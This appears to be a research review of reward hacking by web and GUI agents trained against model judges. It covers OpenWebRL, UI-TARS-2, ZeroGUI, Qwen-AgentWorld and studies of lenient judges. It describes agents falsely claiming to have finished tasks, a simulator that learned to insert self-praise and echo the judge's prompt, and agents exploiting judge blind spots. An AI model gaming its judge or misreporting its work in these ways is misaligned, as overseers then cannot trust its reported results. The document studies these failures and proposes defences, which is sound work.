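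Reward hacking is still the more likely explanation for the Qwen3-VL-8B run. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that random errors mostly delay learning, and the same training recipe worked well under the other two judges. Having GPT-4.1 score a sample of rollouts from the start and end of the run would make the case much stronger.

The paper also contains no example from this run, so it is unclear what the agent did. Yang and colleagues did inspect 100 failed rollouts by hand, from agents at several stages of training, and found a few real successes that the judge had missed. This check could not find false successes, because those are among the rollouts that the judge accepted.

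The failures suggest what a lenient judge might have rewarded. In 27% of them, the main problem was the agent's reasoning or knowledge, and on shopping and search tasks it often met most of the requirements but overlooked one. The paper's sample judgment shows a similar near miss, in which the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It applied the five-star filter and named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but the site was searching around Quincy, Washington, and the address in the agent's answer had a different zip code. The distilled judge rejected the rollout for this reason.

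A less careful judge could easily have accepted the answer, since it names a dentist, a rating and a short distance. Rewarding such answers would teach the agent that it can skip the location. The agent trained with Qwen3-VL-8B may have learned many such shortcuts, none of which would look like deliberate deception, but that is a guess.

### A judge trained to imitate GPT-4.1

A typical run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues collected 12,500 rollouts from online training, had GPT-4.1 judge them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, to reproduce the explanations and verdicts. It has about as many parameters as the judge that failed, so size does not explain the difference between them.

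The table shows the success rates (%) of the 4B agent before reinforcement learning and after training with each judge.

| Benchmark | Before | GPT-4.1 as judge | Distilled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60.2 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 47.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepShop | 48.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Average | 52.0 | 68.4 | 68.3 |

The averages are almost identical partly because two differences cancel out. The agent trained with the distilled judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. DeepShop has only 150 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points and the lead may well be chance. WebVoyager has 595 tasks, and its gap is about two standard errors. The difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, not counting variation between repeated training runs. The result is good evidence that the distilled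 judge works about as well as GPT-4.1, but not that the two are equal to within a tenth of a point.

Yang and colleagues also tested the judge on 500 held-out rollouts from different stages of training, which GPT-4.1 had labelled. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them and had an F1 score of 92.1.

The accuracy and F1 imply that both judges accepted about 297 rollouts, both rejected about 152, and they disagreed on 51. These figures don't show how often the distilled judge was too lenient rather than too strict in those 51 cases, which matters greatly for a reward. It could have accepted anywhere from none of the rollouts that GPT-4.1 rejected, if it was too strict in all 51, to 25% of them, if it was too lenient in all 51.

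Lenient judges also get inflated F1 scores when most rollouts succeed. GPT-4.1 accepted somewhere between 59% and 70% of this set. A judge that accepted everything would have had an F1 score of 75 to 82 despite being useless for training.

### Would precision and recall have predicted the failure?

In the test on 500 rollouts, OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, the judge that later worked, agreed with GPT-4.1 more closely than GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B or WebJudge-7B did, although some of the other judges had strong precision or recall. Yang and colleagues didn't train agents with those other three judges, so the test doesn't establish a threshold below which a judge becomes exploitable, and Qwen3-VL-32B might have been good enough.

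*An Illusion of Progress* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge-7B, argues that WebJudge's high precision makes it a promising reward model for reinforcement learning, but leaves the test to future work. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web rollouts with expert labels, WebJudge-7B has the highest precision of the four judges below. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and the benchmark's counts of successes and failures.

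| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 80.3 | 14 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4 | 76.3 | 12 | 64 |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 72.8 | 72.5 | 10 | 63 |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7 | 58.0 | 7 | 51 |

WebJudge-7B has the best precision, and GPT-4o has the best result in the last column. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B leads on neither measure, but Yang and colleagues regard its scores here as a lower bound, because the rollouts lack most of the browser messages it normally reads and include some actions that their own agent cannot take. Its precision of 72.8% is also less alarming than it looks, because only 27% of these rollouts succeed.

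This comparison omits GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, so it cannot show whether checking the failed judge against human labels would have revealed the problem in advance. Other results suggest that knowing which model the judge used would not have been enough. OS-Themis had high precision when Wan and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-VL-8B, but in that system the model assesses one milestone at a time. The OpenWebRL judge assesses a whole rollout at once, from three screenshots and a list of actions.

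Predicting hacking from recorded rollouts has a more basic problem. An agent learns to exploit the weaknesses of the judge it is trained with, so rollouts from an agent trained with GPT-4.1 may contain few of the tricks that work on Qwen3-VL-8B. A better test would be to train an agent briefly with the candidate judge, then have a stronger judge or a person score the rollouts that the candidate judge accepted.

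### The same model supplied the labels and the scores

OpenWebRL used GPT-4.1 to select the demonstrations, set the reward in the main run, label the distilled judge's training data, label the 500 test rollouts and score the evaluation curves.

This is not much of a problem for the agent trained with Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4.1 was a fairly independent check on that agent, because it had no part in the agent's reward during reinforcement learning and came from a different company than Qwen3-VL-8B. The evidence that this run failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the other two succeeded.

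With GPT-4.1 as the training judge, an agent that learned to fool it would raise both the reward and the evaluation curve. The distilled judge could inherit the same weakness. If GPT-4.1 tends to accept a shopping cart with an item in the wrong size, the distilled judge learns to accept it too, and the test on 500 rollouts counts the shared mistake as a correct answer. The 89.8% measures how closely the distilled judge matches GPT-4.1, so it is only weak evidence of how often either judge is right.

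The final benchmark scores are less circular, because other models produced them. GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web, each with its own evaluation procedure. The agent trained with GPT-4.1 gained between 14 and 20 points on all three benchmarks. A trick that works only on GPT-4.1 is unlikely to explain these gains, so much of the improvement is probably real. But GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini are all OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes. For instance, episodes got shorter during training, which could mean that the agent became more efficient or that it answered too soon.

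Model judges can disagree substantially with people even when no agent has trained against them. *An Illusion of Progress* compares several ways of scoring an agent built on GPT-4o. On one benchmark, people judged that the agent succeeded on 35.9% of tasks. GPT-4o's estimate was 47.8% when it judged from a text outline of each page and 31.5% when it used the WebJudge procedure. The official rule-based checks gave 17.4%. With the same model as judge, changing the procedure moved the estimate by 16 points, so the absolute success rates in OpenWebRL deserve some caution.

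Judge errors matter more when a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Yang and colleagues report that their agent solves over 90% of benchmark tasks in at least one of four attempts. If a judge accepted 10% of failures at random, an agent that always fails would appear to solve 34% of tasks by this measure.

Using several evaluators from different developers can reduce the dependence on a single one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks with one verifier and evaluated them with a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. A similar panel for OpenWebRL would expose tricks that work only on OpenAI's models.

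A panel of judges would not expose a trick that depends on missing evidence. If a shop removes an item from the cart after the last screenshot, the screenshots given to every judge still show the item there. Researchers cannot query the shop's database, so the best available check is to have people review accepted rollouts using all the screenshots and, where possible, the live site. The *OpenWebRL* team has released its code and data, so another group could repeat the three runs and do that review.

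## UI-TARS-2, a large training run that found no substantial hacking

In the SeekJudge and OpenWebRL experiments, training with at least one judge led to what looks like reward hacking. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, September 2025) describes a much larger project with a different result. ByteDance trained a GUI agent with 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, partly using a judge that marked a fairly large share of failed attempts as successes. People who inspected the rewards found no substantial signs of hacking, and the agent improved on benchmarks with rule-based checks.

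### Two kinds of web task, with different rewards

In the browsing tasks, the agent answers a question by reading web pages on the screen. The team generated the questions automatically, for example by taking facts about a band from Wikipedia, removing the most revealing ones, rewording the rest vaguely and asking which record label the band had signed with. GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, so the agent can't get the reward just by claiming success or leaving a screen that looks finished. It could still guess, but the team discarded questions that were easy to answer from memory or with a single search.

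The general web tasks are more open-ended, with neither reference answers nor rule-based checks. The team used vision-language models to identify the main functions of 690 websites, then turned these functions into tasks. UI-TARS-2 itself scores each rollout for task success, using the full text history but only the last five screenshots because of its limited context window. To train it as a judge, the team collected annotated examples and used single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model gives one verdict and receives a reward for it.

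Using the same model as agent and judge could hide some failures. If the agent mistakes a greyed-out button for an active one, a judge built from the same model may well make the same mistake.

The team trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO was derived. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in a rollout, and reinforces actions that lead to more reward than predicted. GRPO instead compares each rollout with others in a group. In some settings the team also used length penalties, partly to discourage the agent from stopping too soon.

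### What the team checked

Training rewards rose steadily on both kinds of task, and benchmark results also improved. The manual inspection covered both kinds, but the general web tasks are the more important test because they were the only ones where the judge had to determine from the rollout alone whether the agent had succeeded.

The team also tested the UI-TARS-2 judge on 300 human-labelled rollouts. The judge had an F1 score of 83.8 and a false positive rate that the team calls "relatively high" but does not quantify.

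The F1 score does not determine how often the judge accepts failed rollouts. If half of the 300 rollouts were successes, a judge with this F1 score would accept 11% of the failures at 80% recall and 32% at 95% recall.

Other judges with nearly the same input tend to be lenient. Sun and colleagues gave 27 models the text history and the last five screenshots, and the models wrongly accepted three failures for every success they wrongly rejected. In a separate test on OSWorld, the false positive rate was 20% for shorter rollouts and 37% for those longer than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that the last five screenshots cannot confirm that the agent completed a long task. Special training can make a judge much less lenient. On their own benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter judge accepted 40% of failures before this training and 14% after it.

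### Can correct steps outweigh a false reward?

According to ByteDance, a lenient judge still worked because a failed rollout usually contains many correct steps. When the judge wrongly accepts such a rollout, training reinforces those steps along with the mistake, and the team argues that the benefit outweighs the harm.

An invented example shows when this is true. The task is to change the delivery address in a shop account. In 100 rollouts, the agent gets lost 40 times and fills in the address form 60 times. Of those 60, it saves the address in 30, leaves without saving in 14 and makes some other mistake in 16. The judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so its false positive rate is 20% and the average reward is 0.41.

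The 14 false successes could be scattered, with the judge accepting one failure in five regardless of what went wrong. They could also all come from one trick, with the judge accepting every rollout in which the agent leaves without saving and rejecting all other failures. The table shows how far each behaviour's reward is above or below the average, which is roughly how strongly training encourages or discourages it.

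| Behaviour | Scattered errors | One trick |
|---|---|---|
| Gets lost | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| Fills in the form | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| Then saves | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Then leaves without saving | −0.21 | +0.59 |
| Then makes another mistake | −0.21 | −0.41 |

ByteDance's argument holds when the judge's errors are scattered. Training then encourages the agent to fill in the form, partly because of the false successes, and discourages it from leaving without saving, because the judge usually rejects that.

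With one trick, the false successes reinforce the correct early steps even more strongly. But leaving without saving now gets the most reinforcement, slightly more than saving, because the judge misses one in ten real successes. The agent gets better at filling in the form but then fails to save it, so the address doesn't change, however many earlier steps were correct.

PPO's value model would not solve this, because it learns from the same rewards. Once the agent has filled in the form, an accurate value model would predict a reward of about 0.68. Leaving without saving would then earn 0.32 more than predicted, and saving only 0.22 more.

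The difference between the two cases grows over time. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training has the same mix of behaviours as the rollouts the judge accepted in the previous round. The judged and real success rates (%) would then change as follows.

| Round | Scattered: judged | Scattered: real | One trick: judged | One trick: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 30 | 41 | 30 |
| 1 | 66 | 66 | 93 | 66 |
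| 2 | 83 | 90 | 94 | 63 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 | 94 | 56 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 43 |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 21 |
| 40 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

After one round, both agents actually succeed 66% of the time. The true success rate of the agent with the trick then falls steadily, although its judged pass rate stays higher than the other agent's. Until about round 15, the agent still succeeds more often than it did before training, so a developer could truthfully report that training with this judge had improved it.

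### Were UI-TARS-2's judge errors scattered?

ByteDance has not published a breakdown of the false successes, so it is unclear which case is closer to the real run. The variety of websites suggests that many tricks would not last. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its false positive rate was the same in every condition. The conditions differed in how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

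Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when an answer failed on one problem, the model became less likely to give it on others. When the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, close to where it began. With a higher learning rate, that share rose by 60 percentage points, while training still suppressed the wrong answers that earned reward on only one problem.

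If large agents behave similarly, a trick that fools the judge on one of 690 websites will tend to disappear, because the judge rejects it on the others. A trick that works on nearly every website could still spread. An obvious candidate is falsely claiming to have finished the task, since judges often rely on the agent's own text.

The team also suggests that judges may work better for agents than for general text generation because task completion is more concrete and easier to evaluate objectively. This is plausible for many tasks, but an agent can still confuse a judge when the goal is concrete. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that work through software tools, describes using the benchmark's checker as a reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model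 that did part of the checking and led it to accept failures. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

### What the inspection can establish

Manual inspection is good at finding common, visible hacking. A random sample of 20 accepted rollouts would miss a trick that a reader could recognise only 0.3% of the time if a quarter of accepted rollouts used it, but 44% of the time if 4% did. ByteDance does not report how many rollouts people read, how they selected them or which stage of training they came from. Its conclusion that there was no *substantial* hacking is reasonable, but hacking in a few percent of accepted rollouts could easily have gone unnoticed.

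Some failures leave no trace in the agent's text or screenshots, so human readers would miss them too. But people can recognise a trick that nobody anticipated when writing a rule-based check, so human inspection would be useful even alongside a second score.

A single set of 300 labelled rollouts cannot show whether the judge's errors changed during training. ByteDance published only the reward curve, without a second score like the one Wan and colleagues recorded, so the run's unconfirmed gain is unknown. ByteDance could have obtained that score by having people label random samples of rollouts from the start and end of training.

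The benchmark results are better evidence that the agent's ability improved. Reinforcement learning raised success from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Both use rule-based checks, so fooling the training judge could not have raised these scores. The benchmarks are fairly small, and the standard errors could be as large as 4 points for the OSWorld gain and 6 points for the AndroidWorld gain, but success rose on both.

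It is harder to tell how much the judge contributed, because ByteDance trained separate agents for browsing, general web tasks, games and other domains, then merged them by averaging their weights. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tasks with reference answers or exact game scores.

Another experiment supports the narrower claim that imperfect judges can be useful. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, using several judges. Every judge raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified above the initial 22.4%, and the best raised it to 34.3%. But the delivery-address example shows that an agent can improve and exploit its judge in the same run.

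### An earlier negative result and its training budget

A negative result also depends on how long the agent trained. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents in a simulated home and on an emulated Android phone. On the phone, the agents had to open a named app from a set of ten common apps, or from those ten plus fifty more.

The reward came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP compares the current screen with a description of the goal and with descriptions of other goals. If sₖ is the similarity between the screen and description k, the probability assigned to the intended goal is

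p = exp(s_goal/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the formula favours the best match. The agent received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. CLIP's weights stayed fixed throughout.

The simulators also supplied the true reward, which the researchers recorded but did not use for training. The CLIP reward and the true reward rose together, but a gap remained because CLIP made mistakes. Larger CLIP models were more accurate on recorded rollouts and also trained better agents. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, benchmark accuracy did not predict which judge an agent would exploit.

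Baumli and colleagues did not observe reward hacking "within the training budget". They defined it as a fall in the true reward while CLIP's reward keeps rising, so an agent whose real performance merely stops improving would not count. Their published curves compare CLIP's reward during training with the true reward on held-out tasks, so the gap between them does not exactly measure an unconfirmed gain.

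The phone tasks gave the agent little to exploit. Opening an app nearly always makes it appear on the screen, so a picture of the screen is good evidence of success. The agent also started from random weights and could not influence CLIP by describing its own work. But a vision-language model's reward can fail on other visual tasks. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on nut assembly collected high rewards from such a model without ever completing the task.

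The training budget matters because an agent has to produce a trick before training can reinforce it, and a rare trick may need many updates to become common. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the time this took varied widely. Some models trained against a language-model judge settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. The checker's reward and the true reward diverged after about 250 steps in a logic task, and near step 450 with a fine-tuned judge for mathematics. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

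These figures show that a run of 100 steps could end with no sign of a problem that would have appeared by step 500. They do not give a safe length for a GUI agent's training, because the size of a step differs between projects.

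## Agents that say they have finished

UI-TARS-2's judge received the agent's full text history but only the last five screenshots, and many other judges get a similar mix. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reprints, from earlier work, a judging prompt that lists every action with the agent's reasoning and includes a screenshot of the last step. A judge like this gets most of its information about a rollout from the agent's own account.

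An agent's claim that it has finished may be false. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a web agent that had to filter a list. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although it had applied no filter. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its explanation and accepted the rollout.

Nobody had trained this agent against the judge, so the error was not reward hacking. But a false claim of success would be very useful to an agent in training, because the same sentence fits almost any task. There is good evidence that such text makes judges more lenient, but much less evidence that GUI agents learn to exploit this.

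### Taking the agent's words away from the judge

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a small predecessor of UI-TARS-2, with judges that received different information. (OpenWebRL's first author is a different Yang.) GPT-4o generated the training tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged the rollouts.

In the final version, the judge received the instruction and every screenshot, but none of the agent's responses, because the agent might wrongly report success in them. The team also queried the judge four times per rollout and gave a reward only if all four verdicts were positive.

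To test these choices, the team hand-labelled a set of rollouts from the untrained agent and measured each version of the judge against those labels. They then trained an agent with each version and tested it on the Daily part of OSWorld, which covers Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the media player VLC. The two columns of counts below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 47 successful rollouts, the smallest number that fits them.

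| What the judge received | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Agent's success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7 | 61.7 | 29 | 25 | 25.6 |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3 | 74.5 | 35 | 44 | 24.0 |
| All screenshots, with four verdicts that must agree | 61.5 | 51.1 | 24 | 15 | 27.2 |

When given the agent's responses, the judge recognised 6 more successes but accepted 19 more failures as successes. Its total errors, including missed successes, rose from 43 to 56. One would expect this if the judge tends to accept the agent's claims and the agent tends to report success whatever the outcome.

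The first row makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes between the second and third rows. Precision rises 17.2 points from the second row to the third, with 9.4 points due to removing the agent's words and 7.8 due to voting. The trained agent's success also rises 1.6 points with each change.

Those rises are small compared with the noise. On the full benchmark, one agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point across repeated tests, and scores on the Daily part should vary more because it has only about a fifth as many tasks. If each figure is an average of four tests, as in the team's main results, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting any variation between training runs. The 3.2-point gap between the second and third rows is therefore suggestive, but neither change has a clear effect on its own.

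Still, it makes sense that accepting failures would do more harm than missing successes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a positive reward gives the agent more specific guidance than a negative one. GRPO's arithmetic is another reason, at least on hard tasks. In the team's groups of 64 rollouts, a lone false success gets an advantage of about +7.9, but if the judge misses a lone real success, the group just produces no update.

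The problem is reversed on easy tasks. If the judge accepts 63 successes and rejects one, the rejected one gets an advantage of −7.9. But the untrained agent succeeded on only 17.7% of OSWorld tasks, so most of them were probably hard.

### Four verdicts from the same judge

Voting helped less than the number of votes suggests, because the judge usually gives the same rollout the same verdict. It accepted 61.7% of successful rollouts when asked once, and it accepted 51% of them four times in a row. If its verdicts were independent, the second figure would be only 14%.

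After voting, the judge also still accepted 15 of the roughly 25 failed attempts it had accepted before. Voting removes errors that change from one query to the next, which are the less dangerous kind. If the judge accepts a false claim once, it will probably accept it all four times, so voting is a poor defence against agents that falsely say they have finished. The experiment did not test this directly, because it did not include a judge that both read the agent's responses and voted.

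A better judging procedure may help more than repeated queries. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* found that ZeroGUI's voting did worse than WebJudge, which splits the judgement into three stages. The paper suggests that separate stages reduce ambiguity when a model reads images and text together.

### Agents that stop admitting defeat

OSWorld has 369 tasks, including 30 that are impossible by design, where the correct response is to declare failure. ZeroGUI training raised the agent's success rate from 11.3% to 15.8% on the feasible tasks, but only from 17.7% to 20.2% on the full set. These figures imply that its success rate on the impossible tasks fell from about 90% to 70%.

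Yang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The judge may not know the software well enough to recognise an impossible task, or false positive rewards may have made the agent overconfident. Such overconfidence would be a mild form of the problem in this section, because the agent would have learned that continuing and finishing normally earns more reward than reporting that a task is impossible.

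But the same decline could occur with a perfect judge. Giving up never earns a reward on a feasible task, so training on mostly feasible tasks discourages it. The untrained agent seems to have given up readily, since about 27 of the 65 tasks it solved were impossible and giving up was the correct answer. Part of the decline may simply come from the trained agent giving up less readily.

The team reduced the problem by adding impossible tasks to the training set. On the Daily part of the benchmark, this raised success on impossible tasks from 22.1% to 41.3% and hardly changed success on feasible tasks. It also points to a drawback of hiding the agent's words from the judge. A judge that sees only screenshots cannot distinguish an honest statement that a task cannot be done from a false claim of success.

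These results don't show that an agent learned to write false claims. The team measured the judge's precision and recall on rollouts from the untrained agent, before training could have taught it to exploit the judge's weakness. The agent trained with the text-reading judge may have done worse only because its rewards were noisier.

The agent also had little time to learn to exploit the judge. The main run made a single pass through 725 generated tasks, or at most about 42 updates. It also used a KL penalty, unlike the SeekJudge and OpenWebRL runs. Counting the success claims in failed rollouts at the start and end of training would have shown whether the agent was learning to make false ones.

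### A model that learned to praise itself

The clearest observation of such learning comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a model that simulates environments rather than operating computers. Given an agent's next action, the model predicts what the environment would return, such as terminal output or a text description of the next phone screen. Developers can train agents inside this simulation. In this case the policy is the simulator, and a language-model judge scores its predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

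During reinforcement learning, the simulator began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's prompt. Both changes raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

The Qwen team responded with three changes:

- For part of the data, a program checks the prediction and returns right or wrong. The team combined the judge's score and this check in a ratio of 9 to 1.
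- The judge's prompt now classifies the content of each prediction. Where only one output is correct, the judge looks for an exact match, so praise earns nothing.
- Software extracts the prediction from the model's output, so the judge never reads the reasoning that came before it.

The third change could not have solved the problem alone, because the judge has to read the prediction, and the praise was inside it. A GUI agent's final answer presents the same difficulty.

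The 9-to-1 ratio may be enough, even though it looks weak. If the team applied it as weights on a single prediction, failing the check would lower the reward as much as a 0.56-point drop in the judge's average score. Praise would have to raise that average by more than 0.56 points to make failing a check worthwhile, whereas the five scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.29 points over 440 training steps. Where no check exists, the judge's prompt has to prevent praise from raising the reward.

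This is direct evidence that training can teach a policy to tailor its text to its judge. It does not establish how common the behaviour is, because the team reports no frequency and does not compare runs with and without the changes. How well the result carries over to GUI agents is also uncertain. The simulator was scored on its text alone, whereas a GUI agent's text comes with screenshots that may contradict it. The screenshots protect against this behaviour only to the extent that the judge pays attention to them.

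### How 27 judges handled false successes

Sun and colleagues tested that attention on a large scale. They collected rollouts from several agents on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and three people labeled each one independently. All three agreed on 75% of the rollouts. Senior reviewers examined the others together and discarded some, which left 1,019 rollouts, 579 of them failures. Then 27 vision-language models judged every rollout from the instruction, the agent's full text history and the last five screenshots.

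The judges' accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.7%. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept a task that the agent had left incomplete, which accounted for about two thirds of all errors. In one case, the task required the agent to run "git status" in a terminal. Neither the command nor any output appeared on the screen, but judges accepted the rollout because of the agent's narration.

The judges' prompt already included a warning that the action history might contain false claims of success and that listed actions might not have taken effect, but this general warning was evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues suggest that explicitly telling the judge to verify completion might work better, but they leave that for later work.

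They also assembled a hard set of 284 rollouts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, and deliberately set the share of failures at 70%. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Successes accepted, all (%) | Failures accepted, all (%) | Failures accepted, hard (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 11.1 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 7.8 | 22.7 | 63.0 |
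| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 31.0 | 82.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 91.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1 | 45.1 | 97.5 | 31.4 |

The best judge scored 69.7% on the hard set, and the average was 52%. The best judge accepted about 70% of the successes and rejected about 70% of the failures, so its verdicts helped distinguish successes from failures. Because 69.7% of the rollouts in the set were failures, a judge that rejected every rollout would have had the same score without distinguishing between them.

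The team chose the hard set for difficulty, so it does not represent ordinary rollouts. But it may be a better guide than the full set to the later stages of training, because an agent that learns to satisfy its judge will produce more failures that look like successes, and the hard set contains many of these.

Qwen3-VL-8B was the untuned judge in OpenWebRL, where the agent's rewards rose while its performance suffered. In this test, it accepted 40% of all failures and 92% of the hard ones. Its error rates in OpenWebRL may have been lower, because OpenWebRL used a different prompt and hid the agent's reasoning. Even so, results like these would have been a good reason not to train with it. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B was even more lenient, so it would not have been a safer choice.

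### Does the text mislead the judge or inform it?

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the judges' input at a time and concluded that judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen.

| Change to the judge's input | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 | 22.7 |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 | 11.6 |
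| Show different screenshots | less than 0.5 either way | 5–7 |

Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen also made little difference. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its output changed 6–9% of verdicts, so changing the screenshots had no more effect than the judge's own inconsistency. Removing the text had a far larger effect.

Removing the text made the judges less accurate overall, which appears to contradict ZeroGUI. In the table, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points, which implies that removing the text corrected about 8% of verdicts and made about 15% wrong. The text therefore misled the judges in some rollouts but helped them in more. Removing only the thoughts corrected about 5% of verdicts and made about 7% wrong.

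The most likely reason for the different results is the number of screenshots the judges were given. ZeroGUI gave its judge every screenshot from rollouts of at most 15 steps. Sun and colleagues gave theirs only the last five from rollouts of up to 100 steps, so the text was often the only record of earlier steps. Hiding the text did the most harm on the web, where it contains the exact words the agent typed. It makes sense to hide the agent's text when the judge can see the whole rollout, but doing so is risky otherwise.

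These ablations provide limited evidence about the effect of false claims. Removing the history takes away accurate records of clicks and keystrokes as well as any claims of success, and losing either could change a verdict. Removing the thoughts comes closer to isolating the agent's opinion of its own work, and it had a modest effect. A cleaner test would change only the closing claim in a rollout, for example from "I have saved the file" to "I could not save the file".

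Another result does support the conclusion. On the hard set, judges caught planning mistakes more often than mistakes in clicking or reading the screen. A planning mistake usually shows up in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent that clicks the wrong button may describe the click as if it had worked, so that only the screenshot shows the error.

### Why adding more judges helped so little

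Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement between pairs of top judges was high (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71), and it was hardly lower when the two models came from different developers than when they came from the same one.

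They also calculated that for 99% of the rollouts, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is little evidence of how accurate a better way of combining the verdicts could be, because the 27 judges included some very lenient models and some strict ones. The figure would be 100% for a pool of two judges in which one accepts everything and the other rejects everything.

ZeroGUI requires the judges to be unanimous, which is stricter than a majority vote. This reduces false successes even when the judges' errors overlap, but it lowers recall. Neither rule catches a false claim of success that every judge accepts.

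### Training a judge to reject false successes

The judges that did best on the hard set are expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging a modest run of 51,200 rollouts with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $4,000. They therefore trained two smaller judges, called OS-Shepherd, with 9 and 35 billion parameters. Judging the same number of rollouts with the 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $68.

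Training had two stages. In the first, strong judges scored many rollouts, and the team kept a rollout only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. This produced about 96,600 examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to reproduce the judges' explanations and verdicts.

In the second stage, the team collected about 3,100 rollouts that the fine-tuned judge got wrong by default but sometimes got right when it answered with some randomness. The team then used GRPO to train the judge on these examples, which were mostly false successes. The judge gave eight answers for each rollout. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the right format earned 0.1, and an answer in the wrong format earned 0. Borderline cases suit GRPO because the judge can learn which verdict to prefer only from a group of answers that contains both right and wrong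 verdicts.

On the full set, the share of failures that the 9-billion-parameter judge accepted fell from 40% to 14%, but its recall also fell, from 99% to 87%. On the hard set, the same share fell from 86% to 42%, and recall fell from 98% to 66%.

Some of this improvement comes from the judge being stricter, which raises accuracy more on a set where 70% of the rollouts are failures. Accuracy on the hard set rose by 21 points, but balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, rose by only 6. Sun and colleagues say that the second stage mainly changed which errors the judge made and left its overall ability to tell success from failure about the same.

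Even so, the judge became a better source of reward. The gap between recall and the false positive rate, which determines how strongly the reward favours real success, widened from 59 to 73 points on the full set and from 12 to 24 on the hard set. The larger version was little better, so the training data and method mattered more than size.

Like OpenWebRL's distilled judge, OS-Shepherd can inherit mistakes from the models that labelled its training data. The agreement filter removes cases where those models disagree, but keeps the mistakes they share. Human labels for a sample of the unanimously accepted rollouts would show how serious this is.

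In tests on recorded rollouts, including some from three other benchmarks, OS-Shepherd was harder to mislead than its base model. But an agent in training would keep searching for false claims that OS-Shepherd still accepts.

### Better agents also fail more convincingly

If a judge accepts more failures late in training than it did early on, the agent may have learned to deceive it. The increase could also happen because a more capable agent gets closer to finishing before it fails, and near misses are harder to recognise.

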